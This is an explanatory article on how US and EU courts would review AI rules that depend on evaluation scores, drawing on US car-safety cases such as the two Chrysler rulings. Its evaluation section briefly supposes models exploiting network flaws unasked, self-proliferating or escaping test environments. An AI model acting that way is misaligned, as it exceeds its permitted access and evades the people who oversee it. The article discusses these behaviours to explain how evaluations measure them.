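# Judicial review of AI rules that depend on test results

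## How courts review duties tied to AI test results

Judicial review is a court's power to decide whether a law, regulation or official decision is lawful, and to set it aside if it is not. Governments in the United States and the European Union have begun to write rules for artificial intelligence in which a legal duty depends on how much computation went into training a model, its score on a test of dangerous skills, or a finding about how it tends to behave. A company under such a rule can argue in court that the measurement is arbitrary, that the wording is too vague to follow, or that officials denied it a fair procedure. Judges have decades of experience with such disputes over cars, waste water and chemicals, but very little with AI models.

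### Evaluations, capabilities and propensities

An AI evaluation is a structured test of a model whose result other people can inspect. The evaluator sets the tasks, the tools the model may use, the number of attempts and the scoring method, then runs the model and records what happens. A capability is what a model can do when someone prompts and equips it to do its best. A propensity, or disposition, is how often a model acts in a certain way under stated conditions, regardless of its capabilities.

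In a capability evaluation, an evaluator might put a model inside a copy of a company network that has a known security flaw, give it hacking tools and a hundred attempts, and count how often it gets in. In a propensity evaluation, the evaluator might give the same model an ordinary job, such as repairing a database, leave the flaw within reach, and count the runs in which the model exploits it without being asked. A model that breaks in every time on request might never do so unasked.

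A high score on a capability test is good evidence that an AI system is dangerous, but a low score is much weaker evidence that it is safe. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) adopts the view that a system has a capability when it would reliably succeed if it "tried", so a poor score may reflect a weak model or a test that failed to draw out what the model can do. Evaluators try to draw out more by testing versions of a model without its trained refusals, adding tools, or slightly altering the model's internals. Even so, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a statement of research aims, concludes that current tests cannot rule out a given harmful capability or behaviour, and that most risk evaluations underestimate the worst case. A rule that imposes duties on high scorers therefore has stronger scientific support than one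 that exempts low scorers.

The two kinds of measurement also differ mathematically. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, start from the standard model of test-taking, in which the chance of success on a task is

P = σ(a(θ − b)).

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the difficulty of the task, a sets how sharply success rises, and σ is an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 1. More ability always helps. For a propensity they multiply two such curves:

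P = A · σ(a(θ − b₁)) · σ(a(b₂ − θ)).

Now θ is the strength of the tendency, and success is likely only when θ is between b₁ and b₂ (A rescales the curve so that its peak is 1). Their example is a choice between a certain $10, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The expected values are $10, $15 and $5, so a reckless model that picks the last option and an overcautious one that picks the first both choose badly.

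A limit on a capability needs one number, while a limit on a propensity may need both a minimum and a maximum, and the drafter may have to judge how much of the tendency is right for the task. For a plainly harmful tendency, such as breaking into computers unasked, a maximum would be enough.

Propensity tests have had well-known weaknesses. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues list several: evaluators reduce behaviour to a single figure that depends on the mix of situations tested, they often ask hypothetical questions instead of giving the model real choices, and they confuse what a model tends to do with what it can do. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) also criticises hypothetical questions, arguing that nothing about a model's conduct once deployed can be inferred from its answers about described scenarios.

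*PropensityBench* (2025) uses a more realistic test, scoring what models do when they have tools to act with. It compares runs in which the tools have harmful-sounding names with runs in which the names are benign. Scores varied considerably by subject and were worse in cybersecurity and self-proliferation. Across models, the correlation between general quality and safety was only about 0.10, so a model's capability score is a poor substitute for a finding about its disposition.

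Still, these weaknesses may be fixable. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues pushed six families of models towards particular tendencies, measured the shift, and found that estimates from one benchmark predicted behaviour on tasks they had held back. Propensity and capability together predicted behaviour better than either alone. The traits were mild (a preference for red over blue, risk aversion, introversion, and giving opinions on subjects one knows nothing about), and the team wrote easy multiple-choice questions to elicit them. Whether the method would work for rare and dangerous acts is an open question.

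### Four places for a test result in a rule

A hypothetical cyber evaluation scores models from 0 to 100. A lawmaker can use its result in four ways, and each draws a different kind of lawsuit.

A test score can be a *trigger*, meaning that it determines whether a model or developer falls under a duty. For example, a rule might require any developer whose model scores above 50 to file a safety plan. The EU AI Act uses a training computation threshold in this way. Challengers will attack the link between the number and the danger by asking why the threshold is 50, why the rule uses this test, and why equally dangerous models are not covered.

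The law can instead impose a *duty to test*, which requires the developer to run the evaluation before release and report the result, whatever it is. Since no score is unlawful, the accuracy of the test matters less, and disputes shift to the law's wording (which evaluation, how thorough, how often) and the burden on the developer. In the United States, developers can also argue that a duty to publish results compels speech in violation of the First Amendment.

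Under a *pass mark*, nobody may release a model that scores above 50. Because the score determines whether a product reaches the market, challengers have the most reason to dispute the test itself. They will question its reproducibility (whether a different laboratory following the same written procedure gets the same result) and its representativeness (whether the result reflects what happens in real use). A developer whose model passes in its own laboratory but fails in the regulator's will also argue that it could not have known it was breaking the law.

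Finally, a test score can be evidence that an official weighs with other material before blocking the sale or release of one named model. Developers tend to challenge these decisions on procedural grounds, arguing that they never saw the result, had no chance to answer it, or received no explanation of how much it counted.

### Review in United States courts

A developer first has to show that a court may hear the case. The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 (APA), the main statute for suits against federal agencies, lets people sue over a "final agency action" that has harmed them. The Congressional Research Service's *An Introduction to Judicial Review of Federal Agency Action* (2025) explains that "agency" in the Act does not include Congress, and that the Supreme Court has held that it does not include the President either. An executive order on AI therefore can't be challenged under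 the APA until an agency acts on it. The dispute must also be ripe. A dispute over a rule that makes companies change their conduct or risk serious penalties usually is, but a challenge to a rule that leaves their daily conduct alone may have to wait. If an agency labelled a model "high capability" but attached no duty to the label, it might well defeat an early suit on this ground.

*Statutory authority.* The court next decides whether Congress gave the agency the power it used. For forty years, judges deferred to an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. The Supreme Court ended that practice in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), and judges now interpret the statute themselves. According to Bolinder's *Dodging Chevron's Redux* (2026), they ask first whether the agency has any power to act, then how far that power extends (including any latitude Congress expressly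 left to the agency), and then whether Congress handed over more than the Constitution allows. They review the quality of the agency's reasoning only after answering these questions.

If Congress told an agency to regulate models with "dangerous capabilities", a judge would decide, without deference to the agency, whether a *tendency* to deceive users counts as a capability. A rule based on such a tendency could fail on that question even if the science behind it were good. If Congress left the choice of test or score to the agency, courts would review that choice more leniently.

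*Arbitrary-and-capricious review.* The APA requires courts to set aside agency action that is "arbitrary" or "capricious", and the modern standard comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983). In 1977 the Department of Transportation ordered car makers to fit either airbags or automatic seat belts, expecting airbags in 60% of new cars. By 1981 the makers planned automatic belts in about 99%, and owners could permanently detach most of them. The department's safety agency withdrew the requirement because it could no longer predict enough benefit to justify a cost of about $1 billion. Insurers sued and won, partly because the agency still believed that airbags worked but had not considered simply requiring them.

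From that case comes the list that lawyers now recite. An agency must examine the relevant data and show a "rational connection between the facts found and the choice made". It normally fails if it

- relied on factors that Congress did not mean it to consider,
- entirely ignored an important aspect of the problem,
- gave an explanation that runs against its own evidence, or
- reached a result too implausible to put down to expertise.

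A judge may not replace the agency's policy judgment with their own, or uphold a rule for a reason the agency never gave. An agency that set a cyber threshold at 50 would have to explain why it chose that figure. The rule would be vulnerable to challenge if commenters had shown that the test missed an obvious class of attack and the agency had not responded. An agency that repealed a testing requirement would also have to give its reasons.

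Commentators disagree about how closely courts should review an agency's reasoning. Bolinder thinks the review should be light and that courts should step in only when an agency acts on something like a whim. The Regulatory Review's *The Future of the Duty to Engage in Reasoned Decision-Making* (2026) urges the Supreme Court to keep a strong version of that duty. The difference could decide a case because researchers already report many flaws in AI evaluations. A light-touch judge would accept a short, sensible explanation, while a demanding one would expect the agency to answer each serious criticism.

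*Technical predictions.* Less than three weeks before that ruling, the U.S. Supreme Court had given agencies considerable discretion over uncertain science in *Baltimore Gas & Electric Company v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1983). The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had told its licensing boards to assume that buried nuclear waste would release nothing into the environment. Everyone accepted that the assumption was uncertain, but the Court upheld it 8–0. It reasoned that judges must generally be "at [their] most deferential" when an agency makes predictions within its expertise "at the frontiers of science".

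The deference depended on the Commission having made the assumption for a limited purpose, balanced it with deliberately pessimistic figures elsewhere in the same table, and openly set out the uncertainties. An AI regulator that predicted a model's future behaviour from imperfect tests could claim the same deference, especially if it published the tests' error rates and admitted what they miss. That would be harder if the prediction led directly to a ban, because a ban is not a limited purpose.

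When making a rule, agencies usually have to publish a proposal and consider comments on it. The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. held in *Portland Cement Association v. Ruckelshaus* (1973) that an agency may not base a rule on critical data that only it has seen, though some judges have since doubted that the Administrative Procedure Act supports this. AI evaluators often keep their questions secret, because a model may train on published ones and because some would teach readers how to do harm. An agency that relied on a secret test would need a way to let companies criticise the test.

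*Vagueness and fair notice.* The constitutional guarantee of due process lets courts strike down a law that ordinary people cannot understand or that leaves officials free to enforce it as they please. The Supreme Court applies a looser test to economic regulation because, as it explained in *Village of Hoffman Estates v. Flipside* (1982), businesses can read the law in advance and ask the regulator what it means, and civil penalties do less harm than criminal ones. Courts are stricter if a vague law threatens protected speech.

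Elon Musk's company xAI challenged California's AB 2013, which requires AI developers to publish summaries of their training data. It complained that the law is vague because it never defines "datasets" or states how "high-level" a summary must be, according to PPC Land's *xAI sues California over law forcing AI firms to reveal training secrets*. Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026) reports that the trial judge found the record too thin to say that the vagueness claim would probably succeed. A duty to run "adequate" evaluations would face the same complaint, and the outcome would probably depend on what counts as adequate in industry practice.

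Fair notice is a narrower defence. A company that loses the argument about what a rule means may still escape the fine if nobody could have known that meaning beforehand. In *General Electric Co. v. EPA* (1995), the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. accepted the Environmental Protection Agency's reading of its own rule on toxic chemicals but threw out the penalty, because a company acting in good faith could not have identified that reading with "ascertainable certainty". A penalty under an AI rule is vulnerable if the regulator settles details of the test, such as how many attempts a model gets or which tools it can use, only after the model has failed.

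When officials take something from one particular company, due process may entitle it to a hearing, often before the loss. Companies have no such right when an agency makes a general rule. Under *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), judges weigh the private interest at stake, the risk of a mistaken decision and how much extra safeguards would likely reduce it, and the government's interest, including the cost of more procedure. Eldridge had lost his disability benefits without a prior hearing, and the Court ruled against him, partly because such decisions rest mostly on standard medical reports by specialists and seldom on a witness's credibility. By that reasoning, a developer facing a ban based on a routine, repeatable score would have a weaker claim to an advance hearing than one facing a ban based on an official's impression that its model is deceptive.

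### A statute and an agency rule with the same words

Arbitrary-and-capricious review applies to agencies, not legislatures. In *State Farm*, the U.S. Supreme Court expressly said that the reasoning it expects of an agency is not the same as the minimal rationality that due process requires of a statute. Under *FCC v. Beach Communications* (1993), a court reviewing ordinary economic legislation asks only whether some conceivable set of facts could justify the legislature's choice, and the legislature needs no evidence that those facts are true.

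Suppose a federal agency and a state legislature each adopt the rule "No developer shall release a model that scores above 50 on the cyber evaluation." The agency has to defend its authority, data, reasoning and handling of public comments. The legislature doesn't have to explain why it chose 50, and its opponents must rely on arguments such as vagueness, compelled speech, conflict with federal law, or undue burden on trade between states. If the statute told a state agency to choose the test, the agency would have to justify that choice under the state's administrative law, though the legislature still wouldn't have to explain the number.

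The difference affects current litigation because most American AI duties in force are statutory. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) counts three states, California, New York and Illinois, whose laws on the most powerful models cover transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

### Review in European Union courts

Who may sue matters much more in the EU. Article 263 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (TFEU) lets a company seek annulment of an act addressed to it, an act that concerns it directly and individually, or a "regulatory act" that concerns it directly and needs no implementing measures. The Court of Justice reads "individually" very narrowly. Under *Plaumann* (1963), a company must stand out from everyone else much as an addressee would, and belonging to a small trade is not enough. In *Inuit Tapiriit Kanatami* (2013), the Court added that a "regulatory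 act" cannot be legislation.

An AI developer cannot normally challenge an EU legislative threshold directly. It can challenge a European Commission decision that classifies its own model, usually within two months, and argue in that case that the underlying threshold is unlawful. It can also raise the point in a national court, which may refer the question to the Court of Justice of the European Union.

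EU judges leave complex technical judgments to the Commission unless it makes a *manifest error of assessment*. This standard is stricter than its name suggests. Under *Tetra Laval* (2005), a merger case, judges must check that the evidence is accurate, reliable and consistent, that it includes all the relevant data, and that it can support the conclusion. This is close to the *State Farm* standard. Procedural duties also offset the Commission's discretion. In *Technische Universität München* (1991), a dispute about customs duty on an electron microscope, the Court held that a technical decision-maker must examine the case carefully and impartially, hear the party concerned and give adequate reasons. The Commission lost partly because its expert group lacked the necessary expertise. A decision against an AI model would be open to the same objection if it relied on a panel unfamiliar with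 AI evaluations.

Under the EU principle of proportionality, a measure must be suitable for its aim, go no further than necessary, and not impose burdens out of proportion to the aim. Where the legislature has wide discretion, only a manifestly inappropriate measure fails, as the Court of Justice held in *Fedesa* (1990) when it upheld a ban on hormones in livestock. Unlike American due process, the principle can require EU lawmakers to show what they considered. In *Spain v Council* (2006), the Court annulled a support scheme for cotton growers because the Council could not show that it had taken labour costs into account. An EU threshold with no study behind it is therefore more vulnerable to challenge than the same threshold in an American statute, provided that someone with standing brings the case.

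The EU principle of legal certainty requires rules to be clear and predictable enough for people to know their position, especially where breaches carry penalties, though a company can be expected to take professional advice. The principle covers both vagueness and fair notice, as those terms are used in US law. Article 296 TFEU requires reasons for every legal act, including legislation. A general measure need only describe the overall situation and aims, while a decision against one company must give enough reasons for the company to understand why it lost and for a court to check the reasoning. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights also gives that company a right to be heard before the decision, without weighing costs as US courts do under *Mathews v. Eldridge*.

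Under the precautionary principle, authorities may act against a serious risk before science has proved it. In *Pfizer Animal Health* (2002), the EU's lower court upheld a ban on an antibiotic in animal feed even though the EU institutions had departed from their own scientific committee's advice. It also held that they could not act on a purely hypothetical risk and needed as thorough an assessment as the circumstances allowed. The principle developed around health and the environment. If judges extend it to AI, it would help a regulator whose evidence is a propensity test with worrying but disputed results, provided the results amount to more than conjecture.

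### Does a capability measure survive more easily?

These doctrines can naturally be read to mean that rules based on objective, reproducible capability criteria survive challenge more easily than judgments about a model's dispositions. If a rule relies on a written procedure that gives a numerical result, a company can know in advance whether it complies, which answers a complaint about vagueness or legal certainty, and an inspector has little room to favour one company over another. A second laboratory can check the result, so the agency has solid evidence in its record and a hearing adds less. Findings about dispositions vary with the scenarios an evaluator chooses, and they are a less direct guide to how the model behaves in real use.

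A criterion's precision is separate from whether it measures capability or propensity. "No model may leave its test environment in more than one of 1,000 runs of procedure P" is a propensity criterion, and it is as precise as any score. "Capable of giving material help to an expert attacker" is a capability criterion, and a company could argue for years over what it means. Vagueness doctrine concerns the wording of the law, so it favors the precise criterion whichever property it measures. Under *Baltimore Gas*, courts defer most to an agency where the science is least settled, which currently favors propensity criteria because the science of propensities is less settled than that of capabilities. A test can also be perfectly repeatable and still have little to do with real use.

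### What courts have decided so far

As of 29 November 2026, no court in the United States or the EU appears to have ruled on the validity of a duty tied to the result of an AI evaluation. A court came closest in Colorado, where xAI and the Justice Department both sued over the state's 2024 AI Act. JURIST's *Colorado sued by xAI over supposed constitutional violations in new AI bill* reports that xAI claimed the Act compelled speech and used unconstitutionally vague terms, such as "historical discrimination". Colorado replaced the Act with a notice-based law in May 2026, so no ruling came. Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) quotes the privacy group EPIC as saying that the new law drops many safety and testing requirements.

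The other AI cases concern different questions. In March 2026, xAI failed to suspend California's training-data law (Bloomberg Law, *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law*, 2026). The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, heard the appeal on 18 November, and the judges seemed sceptical of the company's case, according to Atkins's *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law* (2026). The law requires disclosure but no evaluation. A broad win for xAI would still affect other laws, as the research institute LawAI warns that the company's arguments would call into question the transparency duties in California's and New York's frontier-AI laws.

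In September, a judge in Minnesota refused to block a ban on AI "nudification" tools because xAI had waited too long to sue. The judge did not discuss the merits, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*. A federal judge in California rejected the Defense Department's designation of the AI developer Anthropic as a supply-chain risk, finding that it was retaliation for public criticism, according to Law360's *Anthropic Judge Rejects Trump's Nat'l Security 'Blank Check'*.

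The closest recent case that distinguishes measured facts from judgments concerns climate disclosure. On 9 November 2026, in *Chamber of Commerce v. Sanchez*, the Ninth Circuit split two to one over two California disclosure laws. According to the National Law Review's *Ninth Circuit Limits California Climate Disclosure Laws* (2026), the majority let the state require large companies to report emissions from their own operations and from the energy they buy, which it treated as factual commercial information. The majority also held that requiring companies to report climate-related financial risks probably violates the First Amendment, because it forces them to make predictive and subjective judgments.

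That ruling seems to directly support the claim about capability criteria, and a developer resisting a duty to publish its views on its model's dispositions will surely cite it. But the majority also ruled against the duty to report emissions by suppliers and customers, even though those are also measured in tonnes. That duty failed because the emissions were too far removed from the company's own business. A law requiring a developer to report what other people do with its model could fail for the same reason.

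## Crash dummies and seat belt tests: the two Chrysler cases

The closest American parallel to a pass mark for AI models is car safety regulation. Under the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 1966, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) sets performance standards for cars. Manufacturers certify that their cars comply, and NHTSA then tests some of them. If a car fails, its maker can face a fine and a recall. Chrysler went to court twice because the government's test might not give the same result as its own, and it won both times. The 1972 case was about whether a test was good enough to include in a standard. In the 1998 case, the published test left out a detail, which the government specified only after Chrysler had certified its cars.

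### The crash dummy in Standard 208

Few Americans wore seat belts around 1970. The evidence before NHTSA put lap belt use at 20–30% and combined lap and shoulder belt use at 1–5%. The agency decided to require "passive" protection, which works without any action by the occupant. In practice, that meant airbags. Its Standard 208 required new cars to have passive protection at every seat from 15 August 1975. Until then, makers could choose seat belt systems instead.

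Whether a car passed depended mostly on readings from instruments inside a crash dummy. The tests were a 30 mph crash into a fixed barrier, a 20 mph side impact, and a rollover. The dummy's chest deceleration could not exceed 60 g except for very brief peaks, the force on its upper legs could not exceed 1,400 pounds, and an index of head impact severity could not exceed 1,000.

In *Chrysler Corporation v. Department of Transportation* (1972), Chrysler, Ford, American Motors, Jeep and an association of importers challenged the standard in the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court. NHTSA argued that judges could check little beyond its procedure, but the court disagreed and reviewed the technical record.

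The manufacturers still lost their broadest argument, that NHTSA could require only devices that already existed in finished form. The court noted that Congress had passed the Act to push the industry to develop new technology, and that a House committee had rejected amendments tying standards to the industry's own pace. NHTSA could not demand the impossible or drive a manufacturer out of business, but it could set targets that required manufacturers to spend more on safety. The court also let NHTSA choose airbags over belts, despite a Swedish study of more than 28,000 accidents in which nobody wearing a lap and shoulder belt died at speeds below 60 mph. On the court's reasoning about new technology, an AI regulator with similar powers could set a safety target that no current model meets.

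### "Stated in objective terms"

The manufacturers won their challenge to the test dummy. The Act requires every standard to be practicable, meet the need for safety, and be "stated in objective terms". A House committee report explained that measurement should settle whether a car complies, without subjective judgment.

NHTSA had taken its dummy from J963, a recommended practice of the Society of Automotive Engineers. The Sixth Circuit found gaps in at least three places:

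- The neck could be very stiff, very flexible or anything in between, which changed the forces on the head.
- The chest could vary so much that two dummies, both meeting the specification, might record very different decelerations in the same crash.
- The head had to resemble a human head in shape and have a pliable covering, but J963 did not give the covering's thickness or how it should respond to a blow.

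The same car could therefore pass with one dummy and fail with another. The engineers' subcommittee had warned that J963 described a research tool and could serve only as a guide. NHTSA defended the specification as the best available but never claimed it was complete.

The court held that this was not enough. It said an objective test must be "capable of producing identical results when test conditions are exactly duplicated", a rational procedure must demonstrate the result decisively, and compliance must depend on instrument readings rather than anyone's opinion. This definition came from the Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group that had criticised the dummy while NHTSA was writing the standard. The Center still argued in court for keeping the standard, but the court found that it did not meet the Center's definition.

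NHTSA promised to issue a better specification later, and not to count a failed government test against a manufacturer that had tested properly if the dummies explained the difference in results. The court rejected both promises. It reasoned that a company cannot develop a restraint without a reliable way to measure whether it works. The second promise also left NHTSA to make as many as three subjective judgments, including whether the dummies had caused the difference. Although NHTSA could require the industry to invent a safety device, it could not require the industry to invent the test for that device at the same time.

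The court struck down the paragraph that required the J963 dummy and kept everything that did not depend on it. Because the airbag requirement did depend on that paragraph, the court told NHTSA to delay the requirement until a reasonable time after the agency had specified a proper dummy. The court also sent the treatment of convertibles back to NHTSA, since a soft-top car could never pass the rollover test. It did not decide whether the dummy was a poor predictor of injury to real people, or whether the standard was unconstitutionally vague.

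This ruling suggests that a numerical limit does not by itself protect a rule. Standard 208 set limits in pounds and g on what could happen in a crash, but they failed review because the test dummy used to measure them was too loosely specified. The court's definition of objectivity also doesn't favor tests of what an AI system can do over tests of what it tends to do, since software can count unprompted break-ins as easily as requested ones.

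### The partial dissent

Judge William Miller agreed that NHTSA could force new technology, but he would have upheld the standard. The Act speaks separately of safety standards and of methods for testing compliance with them, and he read the demand for objectivity as covering only the standards. In his view "objective" meant "measurable", and a limit of 60 g is measurable whichever dummy NHTSA later settles on. He thought that the majority's definition would even condemn the rollover test, in which an observer simply looks to see whether the dummy has stayed inside the car. (The majority replied in a footnote that a visual check is objective if it leaves no room for disagreement.)

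Miller also reasoned that if the industry could be made to develop the airbag, it could be made to develop the dummy, since testing methods improve alongside the technology they test. He argued that NHTSA owed manufacturers only a complete specification within a reasonable time before the standard took effect. He warned that the majority was indefinitely postponing a device that promised to save lives.

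His approach would suit a lawmaker who wants to limit dangerous AI capabilities now and choose the test later, but it works better for cars than for AI models. A pound or a g means the same thing in every laboratory, so a limit in those units has some meaning even before anyone has designed the dummy, whereas a score of 50 on a cyber evaluation means nothing until someone has chosen the tasks and the scoring method.

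### After the ruling

The seat belt options in Standard 208 soon raised the same problem. One option was an interlock that stopped the engine from starting until the people in front had buckled up, and the belts for the driver and the right front passenger had to meet injury limits measured with the J963 dummy. Ford argued that without the dummy nothing tested those belts, so the whole interlock rule had to go back to NHTSA. In *Ford Motor Company v. National Highway Traffic Safety Administration* (1973), the Sixth Circuit dropped the injury limits but kept the interlock, because an older standard already covered seat belts in great detail, including the colourfastness of the webbing. Nobody had objected to the interlock itself, and Ford had been among those asking for it. Similarly, an AI rule that names a fallback test could remain in force if a court rejected its main test.

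Airbags had no such fallback. Claude Brinegar, the Secretary of Transportation, wrote to Senator Warren Magnuson in 1973 that the dummy had become NHTSA's main concern since the ruling. The agency had proposed a new specification and could not say when it would require passive restraints until it had considered comments on it. In the meantime, it proposed to let manufacturers use the new dummy voluntarily, so that General Motors could go ahead with plans for up to 100,000 airbag cars. A decade later, in *State Farm*, the Supreme Court considered another version of Standard 208. Miller was right about the delay, although NHTSA's own later reversals caused much of it.

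The objectivity requirement came up again in a case about truck brakes, the Ninth Circuit's *Paccar Inc v. National Highway Traffic Safety Administration* (1978). NHTSA's Standard 121 limited the stopping distance of trucks with air brakes from 60 mph. The agency had loosened the limit in steps from 217 feet to 293, as manufacturers struggled to meet it. Truck makers and operators challenged both the limit and the test.

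The court struck down the 60 mph limits because, in practice, trucks could meet them only with antilock devices that often failed on the road. One trucking company had found that 65% of the devices on its new trailers were malfunctioning, and NHTSA admitted that it had done no compliance testing in the year or more since the standard took effect. The court held that an agency that forces companies to install a safeguard must find out whether the safeguard makes things worse.

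The test specified a road surface by its skid number, a measure of friction: 75 for a dry road and 30 for a wet one. The underlying formula contained a mathematical error and assumed a tyre that was no longer made. The manufacturers also complained that the friction of any real surface changes with time and use. The Ninth Circuit applied the 1972 definition and held that the test was still objective, because the same conditions would give the same result. But the Act also required the test to be practicable, and the court held that it was not, because a manufacturer could be sure of passing only by testing on a road slicker than the rule specified.

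NHTSA answered that it tested on a surface with a skid number of 85, which gave manufacturers a margin. The court replied that "informal assurances are not enough". It wanted formal criteria for the skid number and for other details the standard left open, such as the interval between tests, how long a wheel could lock, and how much the track could curve. Small companies that finished trucks on someone else's chassis could not afford road tests. The court told NHTSA to name another method it would accept from them, because later officials might not honour the agency's current suggestions.

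*Paccar* shows a weakness in the 1972 definition. A test can meet that definition by giving identical results under identical conditions, even if no second laboratory can recreate those conditions. A regulated company needs a test that gives the same results in its own laboratory as in the government's.

### The position of a metal block

In the 1990s, Chrysler and NHTSA both followed the written test procedure for Standard 210 and got different results. The standard covers seat belt anchorages, the hardware that holds the belts to the body of the car. The tester pulls on the belt through a pelvic body block, an L-shaped piece of metal that stands in for a person's hips. The force rises to 3,000 pounds over thirty seconds, and the anchorage must then hold for ten more seconds. Neither the standard nor NHTSA's laboratory manual specified where on the seat to place the block.

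Chrysler put the block against the seat back when it tested the design of its 1995 Cirrus and Stratus cars, and the design passed. In July 1995 a laboratory testing a Cirrus for NHTSA moved the block a few inches forward to keep the buckles from breaking, although the standard allowed it to prevent this by replacing the belt webbing with wire rope. The anchorage tore out of the floor after about 24 seconds, at 2,829 pounds.

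When Chrysler repeated the test with the block forward, the anchorages failed too. With the block against the seat back, they held more than 3,600 pounds, about 21% above the requirement, according to a report that Chrysler's lawyer, Lewis Goldfarb, sent to NHTSA. In *FMVSS 210 Compliance* (1995), Goldfarb cited the 1972 ruling and *Paccar* to argue that the agency could not find a violation by changing something the standard did not specify.

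NHTSA conceded that it had never specified the position. It sought a recall of about 91,000 cars based on a 1991 notice, which said that when a standard leaves a test condition open, a car is presumed to have to pass under every possible version of that condition.

In *United States v. Chrysler Corp* (1998), Judge Sullivan of the District Court for the District of Columbia held that Standard 210 was objective even as NHTSA read it, because a block put in the same place would give the same result and anyone could see whether the anchorage had held. The government's laboratory had failed to record exactly where it put the block, but he treated that as a fault in one test rather than in the standard. He also found that Chrysler had broken no law because it could not have known about NHTSA's reading. He still ordered the recall, because the cars did not meet the standard as he now understood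 it.

Chrysler appealed and won outright in the D.C. Circuit's *United States of America v. Chrysler Corporation* (1998). The government argued that fair notice mattered only for penalties, but the judges saw no real difference between violating a rule and failing to comply with it, and they held that a recall takes a company's property just as a fine does. They relied on due process and on the Act itself, which excuses a manufacturer that used reasonable care and had no reason to know its cars fell short.

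### "Ascertainable certainty"

The D.C. Circuit used the test from *General Electric Company v. United States Environmental Protection Agency* (1995) to decide whether Chrysler had fair notice. General Electric had used a solvent to rinse toxic chemicals out of old electrical transformers, then distilled the solvent to reuse it. The Environmental Protection Agency read its disposal rule as forbidding the distillation. Courts then gave an agency's reading of its own rules a "high level of deference", so the court accepted the agency's reading. It threw out the fine because General Electric had not had fair notice of that reading.

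The test is whether a company acting in good faith could have worked out beforehand, from the rule and the agency's other public statements, what the agency required. A sensible reading of the rule is not enough if the agency did not make it public, and disagreement among the agency's offices is evidence that outsiders could not have known what was required.

NHTSA's case was weak by that measure. The 1991 notice never mentioned the block. The agency now wanted it placed 2 to 6.5 inches in front of the seat back, a range taken from Standard 208, where it reflected the sizes of people from an average six-year-old to a very large man. Nothing in Standard 210 directed manufacturers to that range. NHTSA's own diagram of the test showed the block against the seat back, and the agency had run the test that way. Even the laboratory's forward position matched the Standard 208 range only in belt length,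 not in height and angle. The D.C. Circuit remarked that Chrysler would have needed "extraordinary intuition" or the help of a psychic to anticipate this requirement.

The court limited its holding to cases in which the government alleges no safety defect, and NHTSA never claimed that Chrysler's cars were unsafe. The court also left the standard in force and said that NHTSA could have bound Chrysler by writing the range into Standard 210 or referring there to Standard 208. An AI developer that won on fair notice would likewise escape the penalty for one model but could face the clarified test with the next. However, courts now defer less to agencies' readings of their own rules than they did in 1995. Since *Kisor v. Wilkie* (2019), they defer only if the rule is genuinely ambiguous and the reading reflects the agency's considered judgment, so a developer might persuade a court to reject the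 agency's reading.

### What a written AI test would have to fix

Neither Chrysler case involved software, so the list below is an inference from them. In the earlier example of a pass mark of 50 on a cyber evaluation, the written procedure would have to specify at least the following to hold up under both rulings:

- *The model version.* The procedure should identify the exact model, including whether its refusals and filters are on. Chrysler had reinforced the anchorages in cars built after 15 May 1995, so those cars were outside the recall. A developer that updates its model every few weeks needs to know which updates require a new test.
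- *The prompts.* This is the nearest thing to the metal block. The same model may fail a task under one set of instructions and succeed under another, so the procedure needs the wording, any hints or worked examples, and a rule about who may change them.
- *The tools and the test environment.* These include the software, internet access, computing budget and time limit. The procedure should also say what the evaluator may do when something breaks, because NHTSA's laboratory got its result by improvising around a weak buckle.
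- *The number of attempts*, and any settings that make the model's answers more or less random.
- *Scoring.* The procedure should define success, state whether partial progress counts, and say how to treat refusals and crashed runs. Standard 121 forbade wheels to lock "more than momentarily", and a cyber test that counted "substantial" access to a network would invite the same dispute. If people grade the answers, they need criteria on which they reliably agree.
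- *Records.* Evaluators should keep the full transcripts and settings, so that nobody has to reconstruct later where the block was.

The number of attempts matters more than it may seem to. If a model succeeds on each independent attempt with probability p, its chance of succeeding at least once in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

If each attempt independently has a 2% chance of success, the model has about an 18% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts and an 87% chance in a hundred. Whether the model "can" break into the network then depends largely on how many attempts the evaluator chose to run.

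Averages also vary by chance. A model that succeeds 48% of the time, tested on 100 independent attempts, will score above 50% in about 31% of evaluations, even if the model and the procedure stay the same. With 10,000 attempts, that almost never happens. A literal reading of the 1972 definition would disqualify any test with random results. A court would more likely ask how often the procedure gives the wrong answer, as judges did when they accepted known error rates in toxicity tests for waste water.

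An AI regulator has an easier job than NHTSA in one respect, because it can give a developer an exact copy of its test software, while two laboratories can never build quite the same dummy. If the regulator prefers to keep its questions secret, it could still publish the method and sample tasks, but a developer that failed the secret tasks would argue that it had no way to check its own compliance.

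A fully fixed procedure also conflicts with the purpose of a capability test, which is to draw out a model's best performance. If the rule freezes the prompts and tools, the test may miss skills that a more inventive user would find. If the rule leaves them open, it has the same gap as Standard 210. The D.C. Circuit suggested a solution when it said that NHTSA could have written a range of positions into the standard. An AI rule could likewise set a range, requiring a model to score below 50 under any prompt of a described kind, with any of a list of tools, within a stated budget. A general announcement that the model must pass under all conditions would too closely resemble the 1991 notice.

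### How far the 1972 ruling reaches

In its 1972 ruling, the Sixth Circuit interpreted a statute that required car safety standards to be "objective". It drew its definition from the word itself and the committee report explaining it, and expressly adopted that definition for the context of that case. If a different statute told an agency to require "appropriate" evaluations, an AI developer could cite the ruling as persuasive reasoning, but no court would have to follow it.

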